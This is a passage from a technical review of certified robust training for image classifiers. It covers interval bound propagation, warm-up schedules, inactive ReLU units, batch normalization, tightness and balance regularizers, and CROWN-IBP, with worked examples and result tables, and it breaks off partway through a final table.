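Weights drawn independently at random almost never give exact bounds, because the weights in different layers have to match each other, which takes training. In a two-layer linear network, IBP is exact only if, for each input-output pair, all the nonzero paths through the hidden units have the same sign. The example network violates this condition for x₁, which affects the margin by +1 through unit A and by −1 through unit B. It meets the condition for x₂, whose paths both have a positive effect. If the combined matrix W₂W₁ is d × d and no matrix has a zero entry, only 2d − 1 of the d²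 signs in W₂W₁ can be chosen freely if the bounds are exact. With d = 500, that is 999 signs out of 250,000.

Mao and colleagues also prove that, under strict conditions, IBP training pushes in this direction. A very small gradient step on the difference between the loss at radius ε and the loss at radius 0 does not lower the tightness. The network must be linear and equally tight for every input and output, and changing the weights must affect the true widths much less than it affects the IBP widths. The theorem gives only the direction in which tightness changes after one small step, so it cannot be used to predict how many epochs training needs.

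ReLU networks behave similarly in the cases Mao and colleagues checked. They prove that a two-layer ReLU network with a wide hidden layer has about √2 times the tightness of the linear network at initialization. In deeper networks, they measured tightness at initialization for radii so small that no ReLU switches on or off, and it again fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

They then measured four-layer convolutional networks after training on CIFAR-10:

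| Training | Tightness at ε = 2/255 | Tightness at ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 0.977 |

IBP training made the bounds nearly exact at the larger radius, while adversarial training left them extremely loose. In a smaller network trained at many radii, the tightness after IBP training rose steadily with ε, up to 0.98. This plausibly explains the ramp, since each increase in ε requires somewhat tighter bounds than the network has, and a gradual rise lets the weights adjust in small steps. But Mao and colleagues compared networks after training and did not follow one network during its ramp, so their results help explain what training has to achieve but don't show that it must take 1,600 epochs.

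### When training provably converges

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, proved that IBP training can succeed without a ramp if the radius is small enough and the network is wide enough. Under these conditions, with high probability over the random starting weights, IBP certifies every training example at the end of training.

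The proof covers a ReLU network with one hidden layer and two classes. Training changes only the hidden layer's weights, follows the gradient continuously instead of in steps, and keeps the radius fixed. The proof also assumes that no two perturbed inputs from different examples are multiples of each other.

With N training examples and d input values, the proof requires ε to be below a constant times

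p²λ₀² / (d²·⁵N⁴)

where p is the allowed probability of failure and λ₀ depends on how differently the training examples affect the network at initialization. There is a further limit on ε as well. Wang and colleagues print N³ in the theorem, but their derivation gives N⁴. The theorem also has a plus sign in the width condition where the derivation has a minus. Only the minus agrees with their statement that a larger ε requires a wider network.

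For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, d²·⁵N⁴ is about 3 × 10²⁷, so the theorem applies only to radii far smaller than 8/255. Above the limit, it gives no guarantee at any network width, but this doesn't prove that training must fail.

A small version of the explosion appears in the proof by Wang and colleagues. They bound the initial ordinary loss by a quantity that doesn't grow with the number of hidden units, m, but their bound on the initial IBP loss has an additional term proportional to √m · d · ε. As with the difference gain, this happens because the hidden units' ordinary contributions largely cancel, while their interval widths do not. Widening the network usually makes convergence easier to prove, but here it also raises the starting loss, so ε must be small to limit the extra term.

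Wang and colleagues trained networks at a fixed radius for 70 epochs to distinguish the digits 2 and 5 in MNIST. At ε = 0.04, the training error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 hidden units. At larger radii it approached 50%, the error rate of random guessing. These networks had only one hidden layer, so training at a fixed radius can fail even when the bounds don't grow over many layers.

Wang and colleagues don't include a ramp in either the theorem or the experiment, and they leave its effect to future work. Their results support starting with a small radius but don't give a minimum length for the ramp to the target radius.

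## Inactive ReLU units, batch normalization and warm-up regularizers

Too many ReLU units become inactive during training, and Shi and colleagues give this as another reason for the long warm-ups. An inactive unit outputs an interval of width zero, so turning units off is an easy way to tighten the bounds, but it leaves the network with fewer units to distinguish images.

### One unit in three states

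Suppose a unit's input has an interval of width 0.4. The width that the unit passes on depends on where the interval lies:

| State | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU | Width passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | [0.1, 0.5] | [0.1, 0.5] | 0.4 |
| Unstable | [−0.1, 0.3] | [0, 0.3] | 0.3 |
| Inactive | [−0.5, −0.1] | [0, 0] | 0 |

If the next layer multiplies this unit's output by 2, the unit adds 0.4 to the half-width there when it is active, 0.3 when it is unstable and nothing when it is inactive.

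For an interval with centre c and half-width r, the width after the ReLU is 0 if c is below −r, c + r if c is between −r and r, and 2r if c is above r. Lowering c therefore never widens the output, and training can lower c just by reducing the unit's bias. A small change in the bias alters the output width only if the unit is unstable, with c between −r and r, and in that case reducing the bias both narrows the output and moves the unit towards inactivity. Shi and colleagues note that almost all units are unstable at the start and that most gradually become active or inactive, so the pressure towards inactivity acts on nearly the whole network early on. The classification loss can outweigh this pressure for units that help to separate the classes.

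IBP is also exact for inactive units, whose output is always zero. For active units, it loses the link between output and input, so variation can't cancel in later layers.

*Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes two problems with switching units off. A layer whose outputs are mostly zero can represent less, and inactive units get no gradient, which training uses to update the weights. A small change to an inactive unit's incoming weights leaves its output at zero, so it affects neither the ordinary loss nor the worst-case loss. A unit that is inactive for one image still gets a gradient from images that activate it. But a unit that is inactive for every training image gets none, and it becomes active again only if changes in earlier layers happen to raise its input.

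### How many units are off

Many units are off for any given image even in an ordinary network. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a library and benchmark for certified training, reports that an ordinarily trained CNN-7 had 35.79% of its units on for unperturbed CIFAR-10 images. About 64% off is therefore the baseline for judging how much inactivity IBP adds.

In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) counted the units in CNN-7 networks trained for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. They trained one network with their method, SABR, which applies IBP only to a small box around the worst input an attack finds.

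| Training | On for the image itself | Active throughout the radius | Inactive throughout the radius | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 26.2% | 25.6% | 73.2% | 1.18% |
| SABR | 35.9% | 34.3% | 62.0% | 3.67% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 36.5% | 15.2% | 19.3% | 65.5% |

For the unperturbed image, IBP left about ten percentage points fewer units active than adversarial training. The difference is larger for unstable units, which make up two thirds of the adversarially trained network and almost none of the IBP network. IBP training makes nearly every unit either stably active or stably inactive, and most are inactive.

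Inactive ReLU units affect how interval widths grow. The derivation of the difference gain assumed that a ReLU halves the average width, which requires the interval centres to be distributed symmetrically around zero. Müller and colleagues point out that trained networks have more negative centres than positive ones. For very small intervals, the share of the width that a ReLU layer passes on then equals the share of active units, which may be well below half. They also prove that with this skew, the average output width grows more than proportionally with the input width. For example, a unit with centre −0.3 and half-width 0.2 passes on nothing, but doubling the half-width changes its interval to [−0.7, 0.1], and it passes on a width of 0.1. Raising ε can therefore activate units that were inactive across their whole interval, and training can deactivate them again by pushing their centres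 further down.

Shi and colleagues trained CNN-7 with plain IBP using two warm-up lengths and found more inactive units after the shorter one. This fits the account above, in which switching units off reduces the loss sooner than rearranging the weights does if ε rises quickly. Comparing two lengths shows only the direction of the effect, not how long a warm-up would have to be to avoid the problem.

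Lyu and colleagues found that most ReLU units in their IBP network were still inactive at the end of training, despite a long warm-up. They had followed the training procedures of Gowal and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, with 3,200 epochs on CIFAR-10. In an ordinarily trained network, by contrast, they found that over 95% of units were unstable.

To remedy this, they changed the activation function. A ReLU is flat only on the left, where it blocks perturbations. Their parameterized ramp, ParamRamp, also becomes flat on the right, above a bending point that training adjusts for each unit, so a unit can block perturbations while producing a positive output. At ε = 8/255, this lowered the verified error of IBP training from 70.81% to 67.26%. A leaky ReLU, which keeps a slight slope below zero so that some gradient gets through, reached 68.32%. In both functions, the slope on the left started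 at 0.01 and fell to zero during training. All these networks had the long schedule, so the gains suggest that inactive units were still reducing accuracy after thousands of epochs.

### Batch normalization

Shi and colleagues kept the ReLU and changed the numbers that go into it, using batch normalization. Ioffe and Szegedy introduced this technique in 2015 for ordinary training, where it stabilizes and speeds up learning. For each unit, it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the unit's values over the current batch, then replaces each value h with

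h' = a · (h − μ)/σ + b

Subtracting μ centres the values on zero, and dividing by σ gives them unit spread. The scale a and shift b are trained like other weights, so the network can move away from zero mean and unit spread if that lowers the loss. In a convolutional layer, all positions in a channel share the same μ, σ, a and b.

Suppose a unit's values for a batch of four images are −5, −5, −1 and −1. A ReLU would turn all four into zero. Batch normalization first subtracts the mean, −3, and divides by the standard deviation, 2. With scale a = 1 and shift b = 0, the normalized values are −1, −1, 1 and 1. The ReLU then outputs 0 for the first two images and 1 for the last two, so the unit distinguishes between the two pairs.

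With μ and σ fixed, batch normalization is an affine operation, so the usual interval rule applies. It transforms the centre like any other value and changes the half-width from r to |a| · r/σ. If each value in the example has a half-width of 0.4, the interval for the third image changes from [−1.4, −0.6] to [0.8, 1.2], and the unit goes from inactive to active for that image. The interval is also half as wide because σ is 2 in this example. If σ were 0.5, it would be twice as wide as before.

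Shi and colleagues compute the batch normalization statistics μ and σ from unperturbed data and use the same values for the lower and upper bounds, as did earlier work including *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018). After training, μ and σ are constants, so the bounds are valid guarantees. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch and would change if its images changed, so Wong and colleagues call their use at that stage a heuristic.

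In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues describe computing batch normalization statistics from unperturbed inputs as the best practice, but report two faults in published implementations. Some implementations split batches that were too large for memory and added up the gradients, but computed separate statistics for each part. Others changed the statistics between the attack and the ordinary loss within a single training step, which in effect compared two different networks. Mao and colleagues now set the statistics once per batch. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the correction alone made little difference to plain IBP, with certified accuracy of 93.1% in the literature and 93.18% in their code with the same settings. Accuracy reached 93.8% after they tuned the settings, though they caution that the effects of the correction and the tuning are hard to separate.

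### Centring and scaling

Shi and colleagues tested which part of batch normalization helps by training CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for 160 epochs, with centring and scaling switched on or off separately. The last row has the same error rates as their complete method, so the runs in the other rows apparently also used IBP initialization and the regularizers described below. The unstable share is the remainder after subtracting the active and inactive shares.

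| Centring | Scaling | Active | Inactive | Unstable | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 7.37% | 90.57% | 2.06% | 57.36% | 69.91% |
| Yes | No | 13.48% | 84.73% | 1.79% | 55.36% | 68.07% |
| No | Yes | 16.94% | 80.40% | 2.66% | 54.41% | 67.78% |
| Yes | Yes | 21.30% | 75.90% | 2.80% | 51.72% | 65.58% |

Centring alone lowered the verified error by 1.8 percentage points, scaling alone by 2.1, and the two together by 4.3. The share of active units nearly tripled.

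Centring helps because it stops a unit's values from drifting below zero for the whole batch, unless the learned shift b moves them back below zero. The benefit of scaling is harder to explain, since dividing by a positive number doesn't change a value's sign. Shi and colleagues conjecture that scaling makes training easier in general, as it does for ordinary networks, and so reduces the tendency to lower the loss by switching units off. The table is consistent with this but can't confirm it, because batch normalization might lower the error mainly by improving optimization, with the extra active units as a by-product.

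Centring brings more values close to zero, where the linear bounds used by Wong and colleagues are loosest. They had found that batch normalization could improve convergence but made these bounds worse. In the table, the share of unstable units rises from 2.06% to 2.80%, which is small beside the 14-point gain in active units.

Before 2021, Gowal and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues had all used batch normalization in certified training, but only in some layers of some networks. Xu and colleagues' CNN-7 had it after every convolutional layer but not after the hidden fully connected layer, where interval widths grow most. Shi and colleagues added it there, and their ablation shows that this addition mattered.

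In Shi and colleagues' 160-epoch runs, batch normalization also lowered CROWN-IBP's verified error, from 68.02% to 66.93%, or from 76.11% to 68.8% with loss fusion. Adding IBP initialization or the regularizers made no significant difference. CROWN-IBP's linear bounds are exact for active units as well as inactive ones, so training favors inactive units less. About 19% of its units were active even without the regularizers.

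### The tightness regularizer

A regularizer is an extra term in the loss that steers training towards networks with some desired property. Shi and colleagues add two during warm-up, one for each problem they identified.

The tightness term compares the average interval width in each hidden layer, wᵢ, with the width at the input, w₀:

L_tightness = (1/(τm)) · Σᵢ max(0, τ − w₀/wᵢ)

Here m is the number of hidden layers and τ is a tolerance set to 0.5, so the term is zero for any layer whose intervals are at most twice as wide as the input's. As the intervals widen beyond that, each layer's penalty approaches 1 before averaging.

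If the input width is 0.03 and a layer's average width is 0.15, the ratio w₀/wᵢ is 0.2. This is 0.3 below the tolerance of 0.5, so the layer's penalty is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. With the same input width, the penalty would be zero at a layer width of 0.06 and 0.98 at a layer width of 3.

Because the penalty levels off, it does little to tighten extremely loose bounds. Narrowing the intervals by 10% lowers the penalty by 0.044 if they start at 0.15, but by only 0.002 if they start at 3. This may be why the penalty works better with IBP initialization, which starts training with narrower intervals. Shi and colleagues observed that the penalty fell faster in the early epochs when they used both.

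Without batch normalization, training can also reduce the penalty without making the bounds more useful. Suppose the layer's ordinary values have a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying all its incoming weights and its bias by 0.4 shrinks the average width from 0.15 to 0.06, and the penalty vanishes. But the standard deviation also shrinks to 0.4, so the intervals are as wide as before relative to the differences between images. Batch normalization divides by the smaller standard deviation, which restores the width to 0.15, though the learned scale a could in principle still shrink the values afterwards.

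The other changes alone did not improve verified error. It was 69.91% in the first row of the table above, compared with 69.43% for plain IBP without batch normalization, IBP initialization or regularizers.

### The balance regularizer

The second term compares the active and inactive units in each layer. It uses the centre c of each unit's interval before the ReLU and the layer's average centre c̄, and it forms two ratios:

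α = (sum of c over active units) / (−sum of c over inactive units)

β = (sum of (c − c̄)² over active units) / (sum of (c − c̄)² over inactive units)

The first ratio compares the contributions of the two groups to the layer's mean, and the second compares their contributions to its variance. The penalty is

L_balance = (1/(τm)) · Σᵢ [max(0, τ − min(αᵢ, 1/αᵢ)) + max(0, τ − min(βᵢ, 1/βᵢ))]

With τ = 0.5, a layer has no penalty if both ratios lie between 1/2 and 2. Shi and colleagues apply the term only if there is at least one active and one inactive unit, since the ratios are meaningless otherwise.

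In this example, a layer has six units, each with a half-width of 0.2. One unit is unstable with centre 0, and the table lists three possibilities for the other five.

| Centres of active units | Centres of inactive units | α | β | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.6, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.61 |
| 2.4 | −0.6, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 | 1 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.6, 0.6 | −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 | 0.67 | 1.31 | 0 |

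In the first row, the average centre is −0.3. The active unit contributes a quarter as much to the mean as the inactive units do, so α is 0.25, which is 0.25 below the tolerance of 0.5. β is slightly too high, and its reciprocal, 0.44, is 0.06 below the tolerance. These two shortfalls give (0.25 + 0.06)/0.5 ≈ 0.61.

The second row shows why the term needs both ratios. A single very strong unit can balance the mean while the other four stay off, but it then dominates the variance. Switching on one more unit, as in the third row, satisfies both conditions. The term doesn't require equal numbers of active and inactive units, and even the complete method left 75.9% of units inactive.

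Shi and colleagues also tracked the penalty in networks trained without it. The penalty tended to grow during warm-up, and it grew most in plain IBP without batch normalization.

However, more active units do not always mean a better network. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues found that TAPS and MTL-IBP, two newer methods that combine IBP with adversarial attacks, switched off more units than IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and still had higher standard and certified accuracy. At ε = 0.3, where it is hard to maintain standard accuracy with IBP, the same two methods kept more units on. Mao and colleagues suggest that performance depends on whether a method can keep the units a task requires. On CIFAR-10 at the larger radius, none of the certified methods could keep more units on.

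### The weight of the regularizers

During the warm-up, the total loss is

L = L_worst-case + λ · (L_tightness + L_balance), with λ = λ₀ · (1 − ε/ε_target)

The weight λ falls from λ₀ to zero as ε rises to its target. With λ₀ = 0.5 and a target of 8/255, λ is 0.25 at ε = 4/255 and 0.0625 at ε = 7/255. If every layer had the penalties from the examples, 0.6 and 0.61, the regularizers would add 0.30 to the loss at ε = 4/255 and 0.08 at ε = 7/255.

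Reducing λ as ε grows suits the way the worst-case loss changes along the ramp. When ε is small, loose bounds hardly affect that loss, so minimizing it does little to tighten them. The tightness term still penalizes loose bounds because it depends on the ratio of two widths, which shrink in proportion when ε is small. As ε grows, the worst-case loss itself increasingly penalizes wide intervals. At the target ε, training is meant to minimize this loss, and a remaining penalty could favour a network with better-balanced units over one with a lower worst-case loss. Reducing λ gradually also avoids a sudden change in the loss at the end of the ramp.

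Shi and colleagues tested five starting weights on CNN-7 with the 160-epoch schedule, repeating each run five times:

| λ₀ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 53.03% | 53.08% | 51.72% | 50.98% | 53.80% |
| Verified error | 66.44% | 66.54% | 65.58% | 65.42% | 66.91% |

The verified errors differ by at most 1.5 percentage points over a twentyfold range of weights. The difference between 0.5 and 1.0 is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Even the worst setting, 2.0, did about as well as plain IBP with full batch normalization, which had a verified error of 67.01%.

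Shi and colleagues used a regularizer weight of 0.5 for all their main results on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For Tiny ImageNet they used 0.1 and attributed the lower value to the smaller target radius of 1/255. Mao and colleagues kept the regularizers in *CTBENCH*, with a weight of 0.5 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on Tiny ImageNet.

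## Tighter bounds and extra loss terms during the ramp

Two years before Shi and colleagues introduced their tightness regularizer, Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, had tried a simpler penalty on wide intervals. They kept the loss of Gowal and colleagues and added the squared interval widths of every layer:

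L = κ · ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ẑ(ε), y) + Σₖ ‖uₖ − lₖ‖²

Here lₖ and uₖ are the lower and upper bounds at layer k. The new term acts on each layer directly, whereas the worst-case loss affects the hidden layers only through the final scores.

This penalty pushes hardest where the intervals are widest. Narrowing an interval by 10% lowers its squared width by 0.004 if the width is 0.15 and by 1.7 if the width is 3. The ratio that Shi and colleagues later used does the opposite, because it levels off for wide intervals. Squared widths also shrink with ε², so the penalty is weak early in the ramp, while the ratio is just as strong then as later.

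### Faster ramps with a width penalty

Morawiecki and colleagues tested whether the penalty allows ε to rise faster. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, they trained a small network with a ramp 2.5 times as fast as the original, which would shorten the 17-epoch ramp of Gowal and colleagues to about seven epochs. The network trained successfully with the penalty but failed to converge with plain IBP, which, unlike the penalized run, never brought the widths of the hidden intervals under control.

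On CIFAR-10 at ε = 4/255, the large network's verified error stayed at 100% for over 100 epochs under plain IBP, even with the original ramp, although its standard error soon fell to about 20%. With the penalty, verified error fell steadily on the same schedule. Morawiecki and colleagues say that ramp lasted 150 epochs, which fits the 350-epoch runs in the first version of Gowal and colleagues' paper but not the later 1,600-epoch ramp. So plain IBP may have spent most of the ramp unable to certify a single test image.

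At ε = 8/255, the verified error after 100 epochs was more than 20 percentage points lower with the penalty than without it. On SVHN, it was about 20 points lower after 50 epochs and 10 points lower after 100. By the end of the full schedule, the error rates were broadly similar to those of plain IBP. The penalty thus sped up early training, but these results don't prove that a much shorter schedule would have reached the same final error.

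The hidden intervals were a few orders of magnitude narrower with the penalty, but the final error changed little. This suggests that much of the narrowing came simply from smaller weights.

### Linear bounds on a ReLU

Another way to stabilize the ramp is to compute tighter bounds. Morawiecki and colleagues illustrate the weakness of interval arithmetic with a square that a layer rotates by 45 degrees. IBP passes on only the smallest upright box around the rotated square, which is √2 times as wide as the original square. After a second 45-degree rotation, the box is twice as wide as the original square, even though rotating a square by 90 degrees leaves its outline unchanged.

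Linear bounds avoid this because they record how each unit depends on the input. CROWN, a verification method from 2018, encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. If the unit's input z lies between l and u, the lines are

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where α is 1 if u is larger than |l| and 0 otherwise. Active and inactive units need no approximation, because a ReLU is already a straight line on either side of zero.

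In the worked example at ε = 0.1, IBP could not prove the prediction because unit B was unstable. Its input, x₁ − x₂, lies in [−0.1, 0.3], so the lines are

x₁ − x₂ ≤ B ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.075

The margin is A − B − 0.5, and it is lowest when B is high, so its lower bound uses the upper line. Unit A is active and equals x₁ + x₂. Substituting both gives

margin ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂) − 0.075 − 0.5 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.575

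The lowest permitted inputs are x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.3, which give a bound of 0.05. This is positive, so the proof succeeds. The true minimum is 0.1, and IBP's bound was −0.1. The linear bound is tighter because the two opposing effects of x₁ partly cancel.

The linear bound also lowers the worst-case loss from 0.744 to 0.668. A network that ignores its input has a loss of 0.693, so training would no longer reduce the loss by making the network ignore its input.

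### From linear bounds to IBP

CROWN-IBP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, gets the intervals of all hidden units from an ordinary IBP pass. It then works backwards from the margins, replacing each unstable ReLU with one of its linear bounds and merging that bound with the layer before, until every margin has a lower bound that is linear in the pixels. CROWN-IBP runs this backward pass only for the margins, while full CROWN repeats it for every hidden unit, which is far too slow for training large networks.

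Training uses a weighted average of the two lower bounds on each margin m:

m = (1 − β) · m_IBP + β · m_linear

The interval and linear bounds are both valid lower bounds, so their weighted average is valid too. In most of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues lower β, the weight on the linear bound, linearly from 1 to 0 during the ramp. With a final radius of 8.8/255, β is 0.75 when ε reaches 2.2/255 and 0.25 when it reaches 6.6/255. In the worked example, β = 0.5 gives a margin bound of −0.025 and a loss of 0.706, slightly above the loss of a network that ignores its input. The linear bound therefore needs a large weight until training has tightened the network's intervals.

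Zhang and colleagues tracked the difference between the two bounds during the ramp. It was large at the start and close to zero at the end, so switching to pure IBP when β reaches zero hardly changes the loss.

They make the switch because training on linear bounds alone works poorly at large radii. They compared CROWN-IBP with an earlier method based only on linear bounds, training a four-layer MNIST network with each while ε rose from 0 to 0.3 over 60 epochs. They measured weight size by the largest sum of absolute weights in the second layer. Under the earlier method, this sum never grew, and it began to fall at about ε = 0.2, while the verified error climbed. Under CROWN-IBP, it kept growing, and the verified error did not rise much. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that purely linear bounds make the optimizer shrink the weights too much, which leaves the network unable to fit the data.

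They also suggest why IBP is easier to optimize. Computing interval bounds is equivalent to running a second ReLU network of the same depth, which takes the images x − ε and x + ε and outputs the worst-case margins, so IBP training is ordinary training of that second network. Linear bounds correspond to a much more complicated network. Zhang and colleagues treat the question of why IBP is easier to optimize as open.

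IBP's own bounds also work best for verifying a network trained with IBP. When Zhang and colleagues checked a small IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, its verified error was 73.34% with IBP and 82.68% with CROWN. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, it was 16.76% with IBP and 99.57% with CROWN. Lyu and colleagues traced this to CROWN's choice of lines. For unit B, CROWN's lower line falls to −0.1 at the left end, while IBP's lower bound is 0 because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. They proved that with better-chosen lines, CROWN's bounds are always tighter than IBP's.

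At small radii, training can use linear bounds until the end. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout and reached a verified error of 46.03%, compared with 55.21% for IBP with the same κ.

### Stability across designs and ramp lengths

Zhang and colleagues also tested short ramps of 10 to 60 epochs on 18 network designs for MNIST, and CROWN-IBP again did better than IBP across these lengths. The table gives the best, median and worst verified errors for the longest ramps on each dataset.

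| Networks | κ | IBP | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.4, ten small | 0 throughout | 16.72 / 18.89 / 37.42% | 15.38 / 18.57 / 24.56% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.4, eight medium | 0 throughout | 15.17 / 16.54 / 18.98% | 12.96 / 13.43 / 14.25% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, nine small | 0 throughout | 72.07 / 73.34 / 73.88% | 71.28 / 72.15 / 73.66% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, eight medium | 0 throughout | 72.75 / 73.23 / 73.82% | 70.79 / 71.61 / 72.29% |
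| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, eight medium | from 1 to 1/2 | 74.84 / 75.59 / 97.93% | 73.48 / 74.69 / 76.66% |

On the small MNIST networks, CROWN-IBP improved the median by 0.3 points and the worst result by almost 13. On the medium networks, it improved every figure by two to five points. The gains on CIFAR-10 were mostly between 0.2 and two points, apart from one IBP network that ended with a verified error of 97.93% after a 120-epoch ramp.

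That network's standard error was 54.12%, in line with the others, so it had learned to classify images. But its bounds were so loose that they proved almost none of its answers. This failure differs from that of the MNIST networks, which ignored their input, and it happened even though the ordinary loss kept half the weight, a setting that usually makes training more stable. The ordinary loss may keep a network from collapsing without tightening its bounds.

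Zhang and colleagues also trained ten small MNIST networks five times each with CROWN-IBP. The standard deviation of each network's verified error across the five runs was at most 0.9 percentage points, so most of the spread between designs was not due to chance. They did not do the same for IBP, so it is hard to tell how much of its wider spread came from unlucky starting weights.

On MNIST at small radii, shorter ramps gave lower verified errors than longer ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting in longer runs. At ε = 0.1, one CROWN-IBP network had a verified error of 0.01% on the training images and 5.63% on the test images. Adding a small penalty on the absolute size of the weights lowered the verified test error to 3.60%.

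### Loss fusion

The backward pass of CROWN-IBP has to propagate a separate linear function for each wrong class, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of wrong classes. Each image has nine wrong classes in CIFAR-10 and 199 in Tiny ImageNet.

With loss fusion, Xu and colleagues bound the cross-entropy loss itself by treating it as one more operation at the end of the network. The backward pass then starts from a single number and carries one linear function, however many classes there are. They report that this made training about a hundred times more efficient on the datasets with many classes. However, the loss contains exponentials of the class scores, so bounding it directly requires further linear approximations beyond those for the ReLUs.

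Using fusion and a 2,000-epoch schedule, Xu and colleagues reached a verified error of 66.62% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, slightly better than the 66.94% that Zhang and colleagues obtained without fusion. Shi and colleagues found that fusion tends to need more epochs to give good results and sometimes does worse than plain IBP on short schedules.

They saw the largest difference at ε = 2/255, when they kept using the linear bounds after the ramp. The verified error was 43.61% without fusion and 60.44% with it. Loss fusion therefore reduced the computation per step but seems to have increased the number of steps training needed, which may partly explain why Xu and colleagues still used a 900-epoch warm-up.

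### A ReLU with a ceiling

ParamRamp, the activation function of Lyu and colleagues, leaves the bounding method alone and changes what there is to bound. Once its small left slope has fallen to zero, it outputs

min(max(z, 0), r)

where r is the bending point. Like a ReLU, it never decreases as z rises, so IBP can still apply it separately to the lower and upper bounds.

With r = 1, ParamRamp acts like a ReLU below 1 but maps the interval [1.2, 1.6] to [1, 1], which has zero width. A unit can therefore output 0 for some images and 1 for others while blocking perturbations to both.

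During the ramp, the ceiling also lets training tighten the bounds of strongly positive units by pushing them up, whereas a ReLU would have to be switched off. For example, an input interval of [0.7, 1.1] becomes [0.7, 1], and raising the input's centre by 0.3 reduces the output width from 0.3 to zero.

Shi and colleagues list a verified error of 65.08% for CROWN-IBP with the ParamRamp activation on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, compared with 66.94% for CROWN-IBP with ReLUs. Lyu and colleagues verified the ParamRamp network with a tighter method than IBP, so some of the improvement may come from the verification method rather than the activation. They also kept the 3,200-epoch schedule, so the result doesn't show whether ParamRamp would allow a shorter ramp.

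### When tighter bounds train worse

IBP initialization and the warm-up regularizers hardly helped CROWN-IBP, whose linear bounds already reduce the two problems these changes were meant to fix. Shi and colleagues suspect that other factors limit training with linear bounds, and cite two studies from 2021.

*Certified Defenses* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues) identifies two properties besides tightness that can affect training, continuity and sensitivity. A bound is continuous if a tiny change in the weights can't make it jump. CROWN's bound can jump because of how it chooses the lower line. If a unit's interval is just below [−0.2, 0.2], |l| is larger than u, so the lower line is flat and the unit's lower bound is 0. If the interval is just above [−0.2, 0.2], the lower line becomes z and the bound drops to about −0.2. An arbitrarily small change in the bias can therefore move the bound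 by about 0.2, and the gradient doesn't reflect this jump. IBP's lower bound stays at 0 in both cases.

Sensitivity is how strongly a bound reacts to changes in the weights. Unit B's upper line has a slope of 0.75. Shifting the unit's interval down by 0.1, to [−0.2, 0.2], reduces the slope to 0.5, which changes how much every earlier weight counts in the final bound. In a deep network, the backward pass multiplies many such slopes together. With IBP, the same shift only lowers the unit's upper bound from 0.3 to 0.2.

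Jovanović and colleagues designed new relaxations with these properties in mind, but computing bounds with them requires solving an optimization problem. According to Shi and colleagues, this limited the verified error results to preliminary ones for a small MNIST network.

Lee and colleagues, in *Loss Landscape Matters*, studied how smoothly the loss varies as the weights change. They tightened the linear bounds by optimizing the lines, which they argue can also make the loss smoother. Their verified error was 15.42% on MNIST at ε = 0.4 and 69.70% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. CROWN-IBP, which ends training on the looser interval bounds, had lower errors of 12.06% and 66.94%.

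## What shorter schedules achieved, and which change did the work

Shi and colleagues used plain interval bounds throughout training. With their initialization, full batch normalization and the two warm-up regularizers, they trained CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs at ε = 8/255 and reached a mean verified error of 65.58%. Xu and colleagues had reached 66.62% with 2,000 epochs, and Gowal and colleagues 68.44% with 3,200. So 160 epochs can produce a better network than the old schedules did, but it is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from a better warm-up, because the network, the batch size and the shape of the ramp also changed.

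### The experiments

The experiments covered three datasets, with the phases again given as nominal + ramp + full radius:

| Dataset | Target ε | Total epochs | Phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 | 70 | 0+20+50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 70 | 1+20+49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 160 | 1+80+79 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 80 | 1+10+69 or 1+20+59 |

Shi and colleagues trained CNN-7, a Wide-ResNet and a ResNeXt on each dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they trained CNN-7 five times per setting and the other two networks three times, and report means and standard deviations. For Tiny ImageNet, they report single values without standard deviations. They verified every network using only IBP bounds.

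They compared their method with plain IBP, which started from PyTorch's default weights and had no regularizers, and with CROWN-IBP with loss fusion. Both baselines used the same networks as their method, with batch normalization after every hidden layer. This makes the comparison fair, but it also means the plain IBP baseline already includes one of the three changes.

The table gives verified errors in per cent. The Tiny ImageNet rows use the 20-epoch ramp.

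| Dataset, epochs | Network | Plain IBP | CROWN-IBP | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 70 | CNN-7 | 12.03 ± 0.09 | 12.04 ± 0.22 | 11.03 ± 0.13 |
| | Wide-ResNet | 12.93 ± 0.17 | 13.10 ± 0.15 | 11.76 ± 0.07 |
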